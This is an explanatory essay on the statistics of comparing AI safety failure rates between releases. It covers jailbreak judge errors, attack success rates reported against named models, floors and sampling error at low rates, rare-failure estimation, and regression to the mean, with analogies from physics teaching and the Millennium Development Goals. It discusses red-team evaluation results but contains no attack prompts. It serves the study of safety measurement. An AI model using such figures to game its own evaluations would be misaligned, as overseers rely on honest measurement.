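A comparison between two systems can be unfair even if the judge is equally accurate on both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both systems fail on half the prompts and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but it reports a failure rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other. This can happen if the judge catches 76% of failures and wrongly flags 16% of harmless outputs from the first system, but catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 30% of harmless outputs from the second.

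In one published case, changing the judge reversed the ranking of two models. A rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

Judges can differ widely in how many successful attacks they detect. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, found that a specialised classifier caught 97% of successful attacks, while three general language models used as judges caught between 6% and 65%. For every 100 real successes, the classifier would report about 117, including false positives, and the least sensitive judge would report six or seven. Adding harmless framing to unchanged harmful text also changed the language models' verdicts between 57% and 100% of the time, so a new release that adds caveats to the same content could appear safer.

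Which of two judges reports more successful attacks can depend on the kind of attack. In the main experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, one of eight kinds of attack had a success rate of 96.0% with a judge that only looked for refusal phrases, 62.7% with a trained classifier and 2.7% with a language model that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. Many of the supposed successes only repeated the request. For another kind of attack, the success rate was 0% with the classifier and 37.3% with the language model. The study covers three small models and 50 requests, and nobody had independently validated the language model as a judge.

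*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with 6,642 human labels and found that the judges' accuracy was close to chance on average. On a balanced sample of harmful and harmless outputs, where guessing would give 50%, one judge's accuracy on responses to unmodified requests was 45% for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for a larger Gemma model. Several judges could agree almost unanimously and still be wrong, so adding more judges does not reliably fix the problem.

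These accuracies probably understate how well the judges do on a whole test, because the researchers had people label only outputs that another automated judge had already flagged. This left out the obvious refusals that make up most results. For comparisons, the evidence that accuracy varies from model to model matters more than the average accuracy.

The clearest example of uneven error comes from Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, who made 225 attack attempts against each of two models. Each model judged the other's responses, and one of the researchers then read every response that had passed:

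| | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate according to the automated judge | 60.9% | 40.0% |
| Success rate after human checking | 45.8% | 0.0% |

Human reviewers rejected a quarter of the attacks scored as successful against GPT-4o and all of those against Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, had often scored Claude's structured refusals as compliance. The judged success rate against Claude rose from 6.7% to 46.7% over 15 rounds in which the attackers refined their attempts. A chart of that rate would show Claude becoming about seven times as vulnerable, even though none of its responses contained usable harmful content.

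Judge error explains only part of the difference between the two rows, which also count different things. The automated judges scored how fully a model engaged with the request, while the human reader looked for concrete steps that someone could use to cause harm. This mismatch is a problem of conceptual coherence as well as validity. Only one person read the responses, once, without recording each decision. Both models were out of date by the middle of 2026.

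But the gap between the models does not depend on that one reader. Riegler and colleagues rescored the responses with three automated graders that all used the same published criteria. One gave 42.7% for GPT-4o and 11.6% for Claude, and another gave 44.0% and 4.9%. The third also ranked GPT-4o as more vulnerable, but declined to score 51 responses. The evidence that the original judges greatly understated the difference is stronger than the evidence for the exact figure of zero.

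### What changes between releases

A developer that publishes a failure rate with each release may change several parts of the test in between:

- **The prompt set.** Harder prompts raise the failure rate and easier ones lower it. Keeping the same prompts doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either, because the developer may have trained the new model on them, perhaps by accident.
- **The judge.** A new judge, new instructions or a different threshold for failure can change the rate even if every output stays the same.
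- **The settings.** Temperature, response length, the developer's standing instructions to the model and the number of attempts all affect the outputs.
- **The safeguards around the model.** Filters may block a request before the model sees it or remove a response afterwards. A difference in failure rate between Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, would reflect their safeguards and not progress in the model they share.

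A change in safeguards can improve a system for users. But when an earlier model is tested without filters and a later one with them, crediting the whole difference in their failure rates to better training is a mistake.

When the test has changed between releases, the most direct way to compare them is to run the old system on the new test, with the same judge and settings. Suppose B's old release failed on 2% of last year's prompts and its new release fails on 3% of this year's. If the old release fails on 7.5% of this year's prompts, then the new one has reduced failures by 60%, and the rise from 2% to 3% is due to a harder test. OpenAI's automated mental-health test of GPT-5 used this method.

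Re-running also lets evaluators link a longer series of releases. If the second release has half the failure rate of the first on one test, and the third has 40% of the second's rate on another, multiplying the two risk ratios gives 0.2, or a total reduction of 80%. This assumes that each ratio would have been about the same on the other test, which is less likely the more the tests differ.

The same judge may make errors at different rates on the two releases, because the new release may write differently. Suppose the judge catches 90% of failures from both releases but wrongly flags 1% of the old B's harmless outputs and 2% of the new B's. The observed failure rate then goes from 2.8% to 2.7%, which hides nearly all the improvement. People therefore need to check a sample of outputs from each release, including some that the judge passed as harmless. The new prompts also need to be fair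 to both releases, since prompts chosen because the old release failed on them will exaggerate the improvement.

Sometimes the old system is no longer available. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out proprietary models partly because companies often update or withdraw them without notice. If the tester saved the old outputs, the new judge can still score them, which removes the effect of changing judges but not of changing prompts. Nguyen and colleagues recommend keeping every prompt and response in order, along with the model version, settings, judge's instructions and rules for stopping. With neither the old system nor its outputs, a tester can publish the two failure rates side by side but cannot soundly calculate a reduction from them.

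## Floors, ceilings and very low failure rates

System B started with a failure rate of 2%, so its rate could not fall by more than 2 percentage points, while System A's could fall by up to 40. This limit follows from arithmetic and applies on any test. The relative reduction has the same maximum, 100%, for both systems. The fall in log-odds has no maximum and becomes infinite if failures reach zero.

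A test can also impose limits of its own. If no version ever fails a prompt, or every version fails it, that prompt can't show any difference between versions. The table shows what happens if a tester adds 1,000 such prompts to the original 1,000:

| Test | System | Failure rate | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | A | 40% → 20% | 20 points | 50% | 0.98 |
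| | B | 2% → 0.8% | 1.2 points | 60% | 0.93 |
| With 1,000 prompts that no version fails | A | 20% → 10% | 10 points | 50% | 0.81 |
| | B | 1% → 0.4% | 0.6 points | 60% | 0.92 |
| With 1,000 prompts that every version fails | A | 70% → 60% | 10 points | 14% | 0.44 |
| | B | 51% → 50.4% | 0.6 points | 1.2% | 0.02 |

Prompts that are too easy or too hard halve the absolute reduction. The easy ones leave the relative reduction unchanged, but the hard ones bring B's relative reduction close to zero, so that A's is larger than B's.

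Test items can also be impossible to pass because they are ambiguous or the answer key is wrong. These items create a floor, a failure rate that no improvement in the system can get below. A judge's false alarms can create an apparent floor in the same way. The arithmetic is the same as for prompts that are too hard, but the remedy is different. The tester should remove mislabelled prompts, because they don't record real failures. Subtracting hard prompts would make the system look better than it is, because those failures are real and a later version might fix them.

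### Normalised gain

Physics teachers have a measure that allows for limited room to improve. Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, compared 62 introductory physics courses with 6,542 students, who took a test of basic mechanics before and after the course. Average scores before teaching ranged from 18% to 71%, so some classes had far more to gain than others. Hake therefore divided each class's gain by the largest gain it could have made:

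normalised gain = (score after − score before) / (100% − score before)

Traditional courses averaged 0.23, and courses built around discussion and immediate feedback averaged 0.48. Hake thought the measure suited classes with different starting points because it had almost no correlation with scores before teaching (+0.02). The plain gain in percentage points had a correlation of −0.49 with those scores, so classes that started higher tended to gain fewer points. The sample was not random, because Hake asked for data at talks and on mailing lists, and he acknowledged that this favoured courses with good results.

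If a score is the share of outputs that succeed, then 100% minus the first score is the baseline failure rate, and the gain in score is the absolute reduction in failures. Normalised gain is therefore the same as relative reduction, 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B, as long as a failure rate of 0% is possible. If the lowest possible rate is f, the formula becomes

normalised gain = (p₀ − p₁) / (p₀ − f)

With a floor of 0.5%, B could have improved by only 1.5 points. It improved by 1.2, which is 80% of what was possible. A's figure hardly changes:

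| Assumed floor | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 60% |
| 0.3% | 50% | 71% |
| 0.5% | 51% | 80% |
| 0.7% | 51% | 92% |
| 0.8% | 51% | 100% |

Removing the impossible items also puts B ahead of A on log-odds. With a floor of 0.5%, B's reduction in log-odds increases from 0.93 to 1.62, while A's increases only from 0.98 to 0.99. The absolute reductions stay at about 20 percentage points for A and 1.2 for B.

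A developer could exploit this sensitivity by assuming a convenient floor, so the floor needs separate evidence. This is easy to collect at low failure rates. B's second test produced eight failures, which one person can read in an afternoon. If five turn out to be mislabelled, and the same five prompts counted as failures in the first test, then B's real failures fell from 15 to three. With counts this small, sampling error alone would allow a reduction of anywhere from about 31% to 94%.

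### Criticisms of normalised gain

Later researchers disputed Hake's claim that normalised gain is independent of the starting point. In *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d*, Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016) analysed science tests from 4,551 students in 89 courses. Normalised gain correlated with the average score before teaching at 0.43, and they concluded that it is biased in favour of well-prepared groups. The choice of measure also affected conclusions about fairness. Men usually started with higher scores, and they benefited more than women in 33 of 43 courses on normalised gain, but in only 22 on Cohen's d, which divides the gain by the standard deviation of the scores.

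A correlation with the starting score doesn't prove bias, because well-prepared classes may really learn more. *Content Sequencing and its Impact on Student Learning in Electromagnetism* (2019) describes a similar argument by Coletta and co-authors, that the apparent bias can come from leaving out other causes of learning, such as students' skill at scientific reasoning. The data also conflict on which measure depends on the starting score. In Hake's courses, the plain gain depended on it and the normalised gain did not. In the courses that Nissen and colleagues studied, the normalised gain depended on the starting score, while the plain gain was nearly independent of it, with a correlation of 0.11.

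Cohen's d would not settle the comparison of A and B either. If each output scores 0 or 1, d is about 0.45 for A and 0.10 for B, which makes A's improvement look much larger. But the standard deviation of a 0-or-1 score depends on the failure rate, so dividing by it doesn't remove the effect of the starting failure rate.

Another critic, Becker, objected that normalised gain depends algebraically on the starting score. For a fixed final score, it falls as the starting score rises. Similarly, reaching a failure rate of 0.8% is a 60% reduction from 2% but a 98% reduction from 40%. Hake quotes the objection in *Lessons From the Physics-Education Reform Effort* and replies that such statistical effects can't explain much of the difference between the two types of course. That seems a fair defence of his main finding, because the gain for one type (0.48) is about twice the gain for the other (0.23).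 The reply is less helpful for A and B, because their figures are close together and their baselines are far apart.

Normalised gain also treats improvement and deterioration unequally, because it can't exceed 1 but has no lower limit. Suppose a developer averages the relative reductions in failures for four categories of harm. Three categories fall to zero failures, a reduction of 100% each, and the fourth rises from 0.5% to 2%, a reduction of −300%. The average is 0%. Marx and Cummings proposed a variant called normalised change, which divides a loss by the starting score instead of by the room for improvement. This follows Sheps's rule, so the normalised changes for a bad update and its withdrawal still don't cancel out.

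### Normalising AI benchmarks

AI researchers face the same problem when they compare progress across benchmarks. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, collected results from 3,765 benchmarks in language processing and computer vision. They note that the useful range of scores is often narrower than the possible range. Random guessing gets 50% on a balanced test with two answers, and mislabelled items may make 100% unattainable. They would have preferred to use a realistic floor and ceiling set by experts for each benchmark, but most benchmarks had no such figures.

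They instead divided each new record's gain by the total gain between the first result and the best one so far. This shows whether progress on a benchmark came steadily or in a burst, but not which of two benchmarks saw more progress, because the gains on each always add up to 100%. Systems A and B would both score 100%.

Ott and colleagues sorted 1,079 series of record results by shape and found that 378 came close to their highest value early and then barely rose. These tests may have had no room left for improvement, but it's also possible that methods stalled or researchers lost interest. Ott and colleagues warn that people may keep using a test after its scores stop reflecting real progress, when developers can raise their scores mainly by fitting their systems to the test's peculiarities.

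### Sampling error at low failure rates

Even on a perfect test, a low failure rate leaves few failures to count. An approximate 95% interval for the risk ratio comes from the standard error of its logarithm. With a failures in the first test, b in the second and n prompts in each, this is

standard error of ln(risk ratio) = √(1/a + 1/b − 2/n)

For A, with 400 and 200 failures in 1,000 prompts, the risk ratio of 0.5 has an interval of about 0.43 to 0.58. For B, with 20 and 8 failures, the risk ratio of 0.4 has an interval of about 0.18 to 0.90. Given the uncertainty in both ratios, B's could be anywhere from about 0.35 to 1.8 times A's, so these tests can't show which system had the larger relative reduction. If the true ratios are 0.4 and 0.5, a tester would need about 28,000 prompts per test to have an 80% chance of telling them apart.

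The intervals for the absolute reductions don't overlap. A's runs from about 16 to 24 points, and B's from about 0.2 to 2.2.

It also takes more prompts to show that a low rate has fallen at all. The table gives the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a halving at the usual 5% significance level:

| Fall in failure rate | Prompts per version |
|---|---|
| 40% → 20% | about 80 |
| 10% → 5% | about 430 |
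| 2% → 1% | about 2,300 |
| 0.2% → 0.1% | about 23,500 |
| 0.01% → 0.005% | about 470,000 |

When failures are rare, a test needs enough prompts that roughly 47 failures are expected at the baseline rate. A developer whose system fails one tenth as often therefore needs ten times as many prompts to show the same proportional improvement.

Small safety tests often record too few failures to estimate a risk ratio precisely. *PresenceBench* (2026), which tests how language models adapt to a user's state of mind, found six safety failures in 72 cases when the models followed an added policy and one in 72 without it. The risk ratio is 6, but its approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 49. The difference was not statistically significant, and *PresenceBench* treats it only as a hypothesis for further work.

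The usual formula for the uncertainty of a single rate is also unreliable near 0% and 100%. It takes the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of large samples follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) that if a model gets every question right, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the result were certain. In their simulations, with true rates spread evenly between 0% and 100%, nominal 95% intervals from 100 questions contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

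Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which stays between 0% and 100%, or a Bayesian interval, which combines the data with a starting assumption about which rates are plausible. For B's eight failures in 1,000, the usual formula gives 0.25% to 1.35% and Wilson's gives 0.41% to 1.57%. Wilson's range allows more for the possibility that B was lucky to fail only eight times. For odds ratios, they found that Bayesian intervals were accurate even in small samples, whereas the standard exact method gave intervals that were too wide.

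### Paired prompts and repeated responses

The intervals above assume that each version answers a separate set of prompts. If both versions answer the same 1,000, the tester should compare them prompt by prompt, counting how many changed from failure to success and how many changed the other way. If the eight prompts that B's later version failed were all among the 20 that its earlier version failed, then 12 changed to success and none to failure, and the interval for B's risk ratio narrows to about 0.23 to 0.68. If all eight were new failures, then 20 changed to success and eight to failure, and pairing leaves the interval almost unchanged at 0.18 to 0.91.

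The two failure rates are the same in both cases, so a reader who sees only the rates can't do the paired analysis. Publishing the result for each prompt, or at least the numbers of prompts fixed and broken, would solve this.

Sampling several responses to each prompt gives a better estimate for that prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) sampled 20 responses per prompt from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and found that a single response agreed with the majority verdict for only 92.5% of prompts. With three responses, agreement rose to 95%.

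Extra responses are a poor substitute for extra prompts, however, because failures cluster on particular prompts. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 81.7% of the combinations of prompt and model produced no failure in three attempts, while several prompts failed all three times. If the correlation between responses to the same prompt is 0.5, then 3,000 responses to 1,000 prompts give about as much information as 1,500 independent responses. A tester who treats all 3,000 as independent will report an interval that is too narrow. Groups of similar prompts cause the same problem.

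### When a test finds no failures

Suppose B's second test had found no failures at all. The observed relative reduction would be 100%, but the true failure rate need not be zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

upper limit = 3 / n

By the "rule of three", no failures in 1,000 prompts is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures per million requests. On a test of 100 prompts, a system with B's later failure rate of 0.8% would have a 45% chance of a perfect score.

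Common safety tests are too small to reliably detect a failure rate of 0.1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model with that true rate would have a 73% chance of showing no failures on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests. Getting that chance below 5% takes more than 2,995 prompts, and the largest test the paper reviewed had 2,100. If a model had no failures on that test, the upper limit on its failure rate would be 0.14%.

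A tester can use the same arithmetic to plan a test. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) describes a rule in which the tester chooses a tolerable rate and stops after enough clean results in a row. For a tolerable rate of 0.5%, the tester needs 598 clean results in a row. A system with a true rate of 1% would pass about one time in 400. Passing supports the claim that the rate is below 0.5%, but not the claim that it is zero.

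Several measures of improvement also don't work when a failure count is zero. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so there is no finite change in log-odds and no continuous annual rate. The yearly rate of reduction is 100% whether the fall to zero took one month or ten years. If the earlier count is zero and the later one is not, the risk ratio is infinite.

A common fix is to add a small constant to the failures and successes in each test. If B went from 20 failures in 1,000 to none, the results would be:

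| Constant added | Relative reduction | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 97.6% | 3.7 |
| 1 | 95.2% | 3.1 |

The relative reduction is fairly stable, but the fall in log-odds depends mostly on the constant the tester chose. A ranking by log-odds that includes a zero is therefore close to arbitrary.

A Bayesian interval is more informative than a single number because it shows the uncertainty. If every failure rate is equally plausible before the test, zero failures in 1,000 gives a 95% interval of about 0.003% to 0.37%, which puts B's relative reduction between about 81% and 99.9%. The interval depends somewhat on the starting assumption. Under the Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%, the upper limit is about 0.25% instead of 0.37%.

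The same difficulty affects research on methods for estimating rare failures, because some of these methods often return an estimate of exactly zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, note that two standard ways of scoring estimates are undefined at zero. Their score includes a small shift that gives an estimate of zero a large but finite penalty and hardly affects other estimates. It also has a setting for how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. On small language models, one method tended to do better when both errors counted equally, but another could do better when underestimates counted for much more. Someone auditing for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer the second method, since its errors tend to be false alarms.

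### Estimating rare failures

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that measuring a failure with a probability of 1 in 100,000 takes about a million ordinary responses. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn about rare failures from fewer responses.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activity to make a version that gives harmful answers more readily, and then give each harmful answer a weight:

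weight = probability of the answer from the real model / probability from the altered model

The estimate is the total weight of the harmful answers divided by the number of answers sampled. For example, if half of the altered model's answers are harmful and each has a weight of 1/5,000, the estimated failure rate of the real model is 1 in 10,000. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses. This comparison is weakest for the rarest failures, because ordinary sampling used 10,000 responses per request, which would contain only about one failure at a rate of 1 in 10,000.

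Rare failures can also change which model looks safer. In an ordinary test that used only each model's single most likely response, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the StrongREJECT requests. After 10,000 randomly sampled responses per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

A precise estimate for one request may be a poor guide to similar ones. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request in 25 ways. For one request to Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, the estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about 5 in a trillion with the original wording to 0.15% with the worst rewording. The estimation method also needs access to the model's internal parameters, which outside testers of commercial systems usually lack, and relies on an automated judge. The tests covered only single questions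 to models that don't reason at length before answering.

Liu and colleagues instead leave the model unaltered. They start many responses at once and pause them at intervals to copy the unfinished ones that seem to be heading towards failure and drop some of the others. Each response carries a weight, which its copies share, so a response with a weight of 1/100 might become ten with a weight of 1/1,000 each. The final estimate is the total weight of the responses that end in failure. Poor guesses about where responses are heading make the estimate less precise, but it is still correct on average. The guesses use the model's internal activity, so this method also needs inside access.

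Both methods start from particular requests, whereas Jones and colleagues forecast failures across a much larger number of requests. They estimate each test request's chance of causing a failure, fit a trend to the ten highest-risk requests, and extend it to the larger number expected in use. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The forecasts are sensitive to which requests happen to be in the test, and they rely on the requests in use coming from the same source as the test requests.

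A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten can help a developer decide whether a dangerous failure is likely to appear after release. But it is much too rough for measuring most improvements, since B's failure rate fell by only a factor of 2.5, from 2% to 0.8%.

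## How the starting point affects later improvement

A system's baseline may help predict its later improvement. A system that fails on 40% of prompts may have crude faults that are easy to fix, or a developer without the means to fix them. Its first measured failure rate may also have been high by chance, in which case the next one will probably be lower even if nobody changes anything. Economists faced all these possibilities when they tried to judge poor countries' progress towards the Millennium Development Goals.

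### Five ways to state a target

In the mid-2000s, the UN, the World Bank and other bodies repeatedly said that sub-Saharan Africa would miss all the goals. Easterly (2009), in *How the Millennium Development Goals are Unfair to Africa*, argued that the way the goals were stated made this likely even where African countries were progressing as fast as others had. A target can require a change in percentage points, a percentage change or a fixed level, and the people who set it can count either the bad outcome or the good one. That makes five kinds of target, and they do not all favour the same AI system either:

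| Kind of target | System A | System B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in failures, in percentage points | 20 | 1.2 | A |
| Percentage fall in failures | 50% | 60% | B |
| Rise in successes, in percentage points | 20 | 1.2 | A |
| Percentage rise in successes | 33% | 1.2% | A |
| Failure rate below 1% | 20%, missed | 0.8%, met | B |

Easterly examined whether Africa's starting position made different kinds of target easier or harder to reach than elsewhere, using six measures of poverty, schooling, child mortality and clean water. Of the 30 combinations of measure and target type, 19 were easier for Africa, but the targets chosen for the Millennium Development Goals were harder for Africa on all six measures.

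| Goal | Target used | An alternative easier for Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Poverty | Halve the share of people who are poor | Cut the share by a number of percentage points |
| Primary school | Every child completes it | Raise enrolment by a percentage |
| Child mortality | Cut the death rate by two thirds | Cut the rate by a number of deaths per 1,000 births |
| Clean water | Halve the share of people without it | Raise the share of people with it by a percentage |

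Judging countries against a fixed level ignores how much each has improved. In 2003, the World Bank described Burkina Faso as seriously off track for universal schooling, although the country had expanded primary education more than twice as fast as Western countries did during their development.

For clean water, the usual statistic was the share of people who had it, but the goal used the share who did not. Suppose access rises from 40% to 60% in a poor region and from 80% to 90% in a richer one. The share with clean water grows by 50% in the poor region and 12.5% in the richer one, while the share without it falls by 33% in the poor region and 50% in the richer one. Similarly, between 1970 and 2004, Africa was catching up with other developing regions on one percentage measure and falling behind on the other. Easterly pointed out that each choice implies a value judgement, and he found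 no attempt to justify either. As coverage rises, measuring the percentage change in the share with clean water gives less credit for each extra person, while measuring it in the share without gives more.

One study tested the target of cutting child mortality by two thirds against historical data. It divided each country's overlapping 25-year periods between 1960 and 2005, such as 1960–85 and 1965–90, by whether they started above or below the median African country's 1990 child mortality. Mortality fell by at least two thirds in 11% of the periods that started above that level, and about three times as often in those that started below it. The typical reduction was 35–40% from high starting levels and 60–65% from low ones.

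The periods overlap, so they contain less independent evidence than their number suggests. But the difference is large, and other data show the same pattern. *Country progress towards the Millennium Development Goals* (Cohen, Alfonso and colleagues, 2014) divided 144 low- and middle-income countries into four groups by income. Between 1990 and 2010, child mortality fell by an average of 74 deaths per 1,000 births in the poorest group and 16 in the richest. In percentage terms, it fell by 42% in the poorest group and 51% in the richest.

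Easterly did not investigate why mortality fell more slowly in percentage terms when it started high, but he explained a similar pattern in poverty, and that explanation could also apply to AI. If the logarithms of people's incomes follow a bell curve, the same economic growth lifts a smaller proportion of the poor over the poverty line in a country where most of them are far below it. AI failure rates depend on a similar cutoff when a judge counts every output above some level of harm as a failure. Suppose the harmfulness of each system's outputs follows a bell curve, and an update shifts the whole curve down by half a standard deviation. A 40% failure rate then falls to about 23%, a relative reduction of 44%, while a 2% rate falls to about 0.5%, a relative reduction of 73%.

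### Whether the goals applied to countries at all

Vandemoortele, who helped design the goals, protested in 2007 that they applied only to the world as a whole. Easterly accepted that this might explain some of the design choices. For example, a global target couldn't require doubling the share of children completing primary school if that share was already above 50%. But he also quoted a series of official statements that graded Africa as a region against the goals, and a defence of the original design doesn't justify those grades.

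Accounts differ on where the two-thirds figure came from. Lange and Klasen (2015), in *How the New International Goal for Child Mortality Is Unfair to Africa*, say that the designers extended global trends in a straight line. Cohen and colleagues trace it partly to rapid improvement in China, Sri Lanka and Vietnam. Neither account gives a reason to expect the same proportional cut from every country.

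The choice of base year also made the target harder for Africa to meet. World leaders agreed on the goals in 2000 but measured progress from 1990, and Africa's child mortality fell by only about 1.2% a year in the 1990s. To reach the target by 2015, the region then needed a fall of about 6.5% a year, instead of the original 4.4%.

*Age distribution, trends, and forecasts of under-5 mortality* reports that 10 of 31 sub-Saharan countries had reached the two-thirds target by 2017, two years after the deadline. That success rate, about 32%, is much higher than the 11% in Easterly's historical data.

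### Fast and slow declines that do not last

For each starting year from 1960 to 2003, Lange and Klasen compared countries' child mortality with their proportional rates of decline over the following ten years. Until 1990, countries with higher mortality had significantly slower declines. The link then weakened, and from 1995 it was no longer statistically significant. Sub-Saharan Africa's rate of decline rose to 4.1% a year in the 2000s. Lange and Klasen were unsure why, but suggested economic growth, more aid, and recovery from AIDS and civil strife as possible reasons.

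It would be natural to forecast Africa's future by continuing the 4.1%. Lange and Klasen argue against this because unusually fast declines tend not to last. They calculated the annual rate of decline in 132 developing countries over successive five-year periods, and predicted each rate from the one before it:

next rate = 1.4% + 0.588 × previous rate

The coefficient would be 1 and the constant zero if every country kept its own pace, and the coefficient would be zero if past rates were no guide to later ones. With a coefficient of 0.588, the formula predicts that a country whose mortality has been falling by 8% a year will average about 6.1% a year over the next five years and 5.0% over the five after that. A country at 1% is predicted to speed up to about 2.0%. Both predicted rates move towards a long-run average of 3.4%. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high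 or low measurement to be followed by one closer to the average. The previous rate accounted for only a third of the variation in the next, so many countries did much better or worse than the formula predicts.

Several international bodies had proposed a new target of at most 20 deaths per 1,000 births by 2030. Lange and Klasen used a slightly fuller version of their model to project which countries would meet it:

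| Developing countries newly reaching 20 per 1,000 by 2030 | If recent rates continue | With regression to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 9 | 2 |
| East Asia and the Pacific | 5 | 10 |
| All regions | 30 | 29 |

The total stays about the same, but it is made up of different countries. Africa loses most of its projected successes because its recent progress had been unusually fast, and East Asia gains some because progress in several of its countries had been unusually slow. Lange and Klasen concluded that the new fixed level would again be unfair to Africa. Another two-thirds cut, counted from 2005, would have suited the region better, with 16 of its 45 countries on course to achieve it.

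After 2015, the global rate of improvement fell from 3.9% a year to 1.5%, further than regression to the mean would predict. The formula gives a fall to about 3.7%, although it describes individual countries, not the global total. The new rate was even lower than the 2.0% that *Global, regional, and national levels and trends* gives for the 1990s.

Regression to the mean also affects what gets credit for an improvement. One study suggested that setting the child-mortality goal might have saved as many as seven million lives, because deaths fell much faster in the 2000s than the trends of the 1990s implied. Lange and Klasen object that the 1990s were so bad in Africa that some recovery was likely even without the goal.

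A single bad year can have the same effect. Haiti had the worst record of 109 countries for 2005–09 and the best for 2010–15, according to Ogbuoji, Qi and colleagues in *Annual Rates of Decline in Child, Maternal, Tuberculosis, and Noncommunicable Disease Mortality*. The January 2010 earthquake made that year's mortality exceptionally high, and 2010 ended one comparison and began the next. Similarly, if an AI developer adopts a new safety method after its worst release, the next release will probably be better even without the method, but the method may get the credit.

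### How an unchanged model appears to improve

The way testers select prompts can cause regression to the mean. Suppose a tester has 1,000 candidate prompts, and a model fails on each of them 30% of the time. The tester runs the model once and keeps the 300 or so prompts on which it failed. The model's recorded failure rate on these prompts is therefore 100%. If the tester runs the same model on them again, it fails on about 90 of the 300, or 30%. Its failure rate seems to have dropped by 70%, even though the model has not changed.

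The apparent improvement is larger for a safer model. If all prompts are equally likely to cause a failure in a given system, the measured failure rate of an unchanged System A would fall from 100% to 40%, a relative reduction of 60%. For an unchanged System B, it would fall from 100% to 2%, a relative reduction of 98%.

Prompts usually differ in difficulty, which makes the effect smaller. Suppose half of the 1,000 prompts fail 10% of the time and half fail 50% of the time, so the average is still 30%. The tester keeps about 50 of the easier prompts and 250 of the harder ones, and on a second run the model fails on about 43% of them. In general, if m is the average chance of failure and v is the variance of that chance between prompts, then

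expected failure rate on the second run = m + v/m

If every prompt either always fails or never fails, this rate is 100% and there is no regression to the mean. If all prompts are equally likely to fail, v is zero and this rate returns all the way to the mean, m.

Choosing the best-scoring of several models can cause the same problem. Suppose a developer trains ten candidate versions of System B, each with a true failure rate of 2%, tests them all on 1,000 prompts and releases the one with the fewest failures. That version will typically have about 13 or 14 failures instead of 20, so the developer would report a reduction of about a third without having improved anything. For ten versions of System A with a true rate of 40%, the best would typically have about 376 failures instead of 400, a reduction of only 6%. The exaggeration is greater for B because random variation is larger relative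 to a low failure rate. Developers can avoid this error by choosing the version on one set of prompts and reporting its failure rate on another.

Small test sets make large swings in the failure rate likely. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports failure rates for extremist content of zero for GPT-5.4, 7.5% for GPT-5.5 and 3.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These percentages would fit a set of only 53 conversations, with four failures for GPT-5.5 and two for Sol. A drop from four failures to two would be weak evidence of improvement, especially after an unusually bad result.

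### Tests built from known failures

OpenAI builds its mental health tests around cases that its existing models handled poorly, and its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) and the cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 describe their main safety tests in the same way. This is a sensible way to check whether known faults remain, but it favours new models when they are compared with old ones.

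The October 2025 update of GPT-5 is the clearest case, because OpenAI had just created two of the thirteen test sets. On those two, which covered mental health and emotional reliance, the update reduced failures by 90% and 95%. On the eleven older sets, the median reduction was 27%. Part of the difference must be real, since OpenAI had designed the update to improve responses in these areas. But failures fell by less in ordinary use, by 65% and about 80%, as one would expect if the new tests exaggerated the improvement. The self-harm results fit this pattern less well, since failures fell by 65% in use, by 61% on another new automated test, and by 47% and 44% on the two older self-harm sets. The figures from use also reflect easier conversations, so these comparisons can't settle whether the new tests exaggerated the improvement.

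OpenAI avoided the crudest form of the error by running the August version again on the new sets. If it had reused a record of past failures, that version's failure rate on the mental-health test would have been 100% instead of 73%.

Fresh runs remove the part of the old model's record that was bad luck, but not the bias towards its lasting weaknesses. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of 1,000 prompts, always on the same ones, and only ten prompts defeat both. On a test made from the old model's 100 failures, the old model fails 100% of the time however often the tester runs it, and the new one fails 10% of the time. Using the new model's failures instead reverses these results. Both tests are misleading, because the models are equally safe. To measure overall improvement, a tester needs fresh prompts chosen without using either model's failures.

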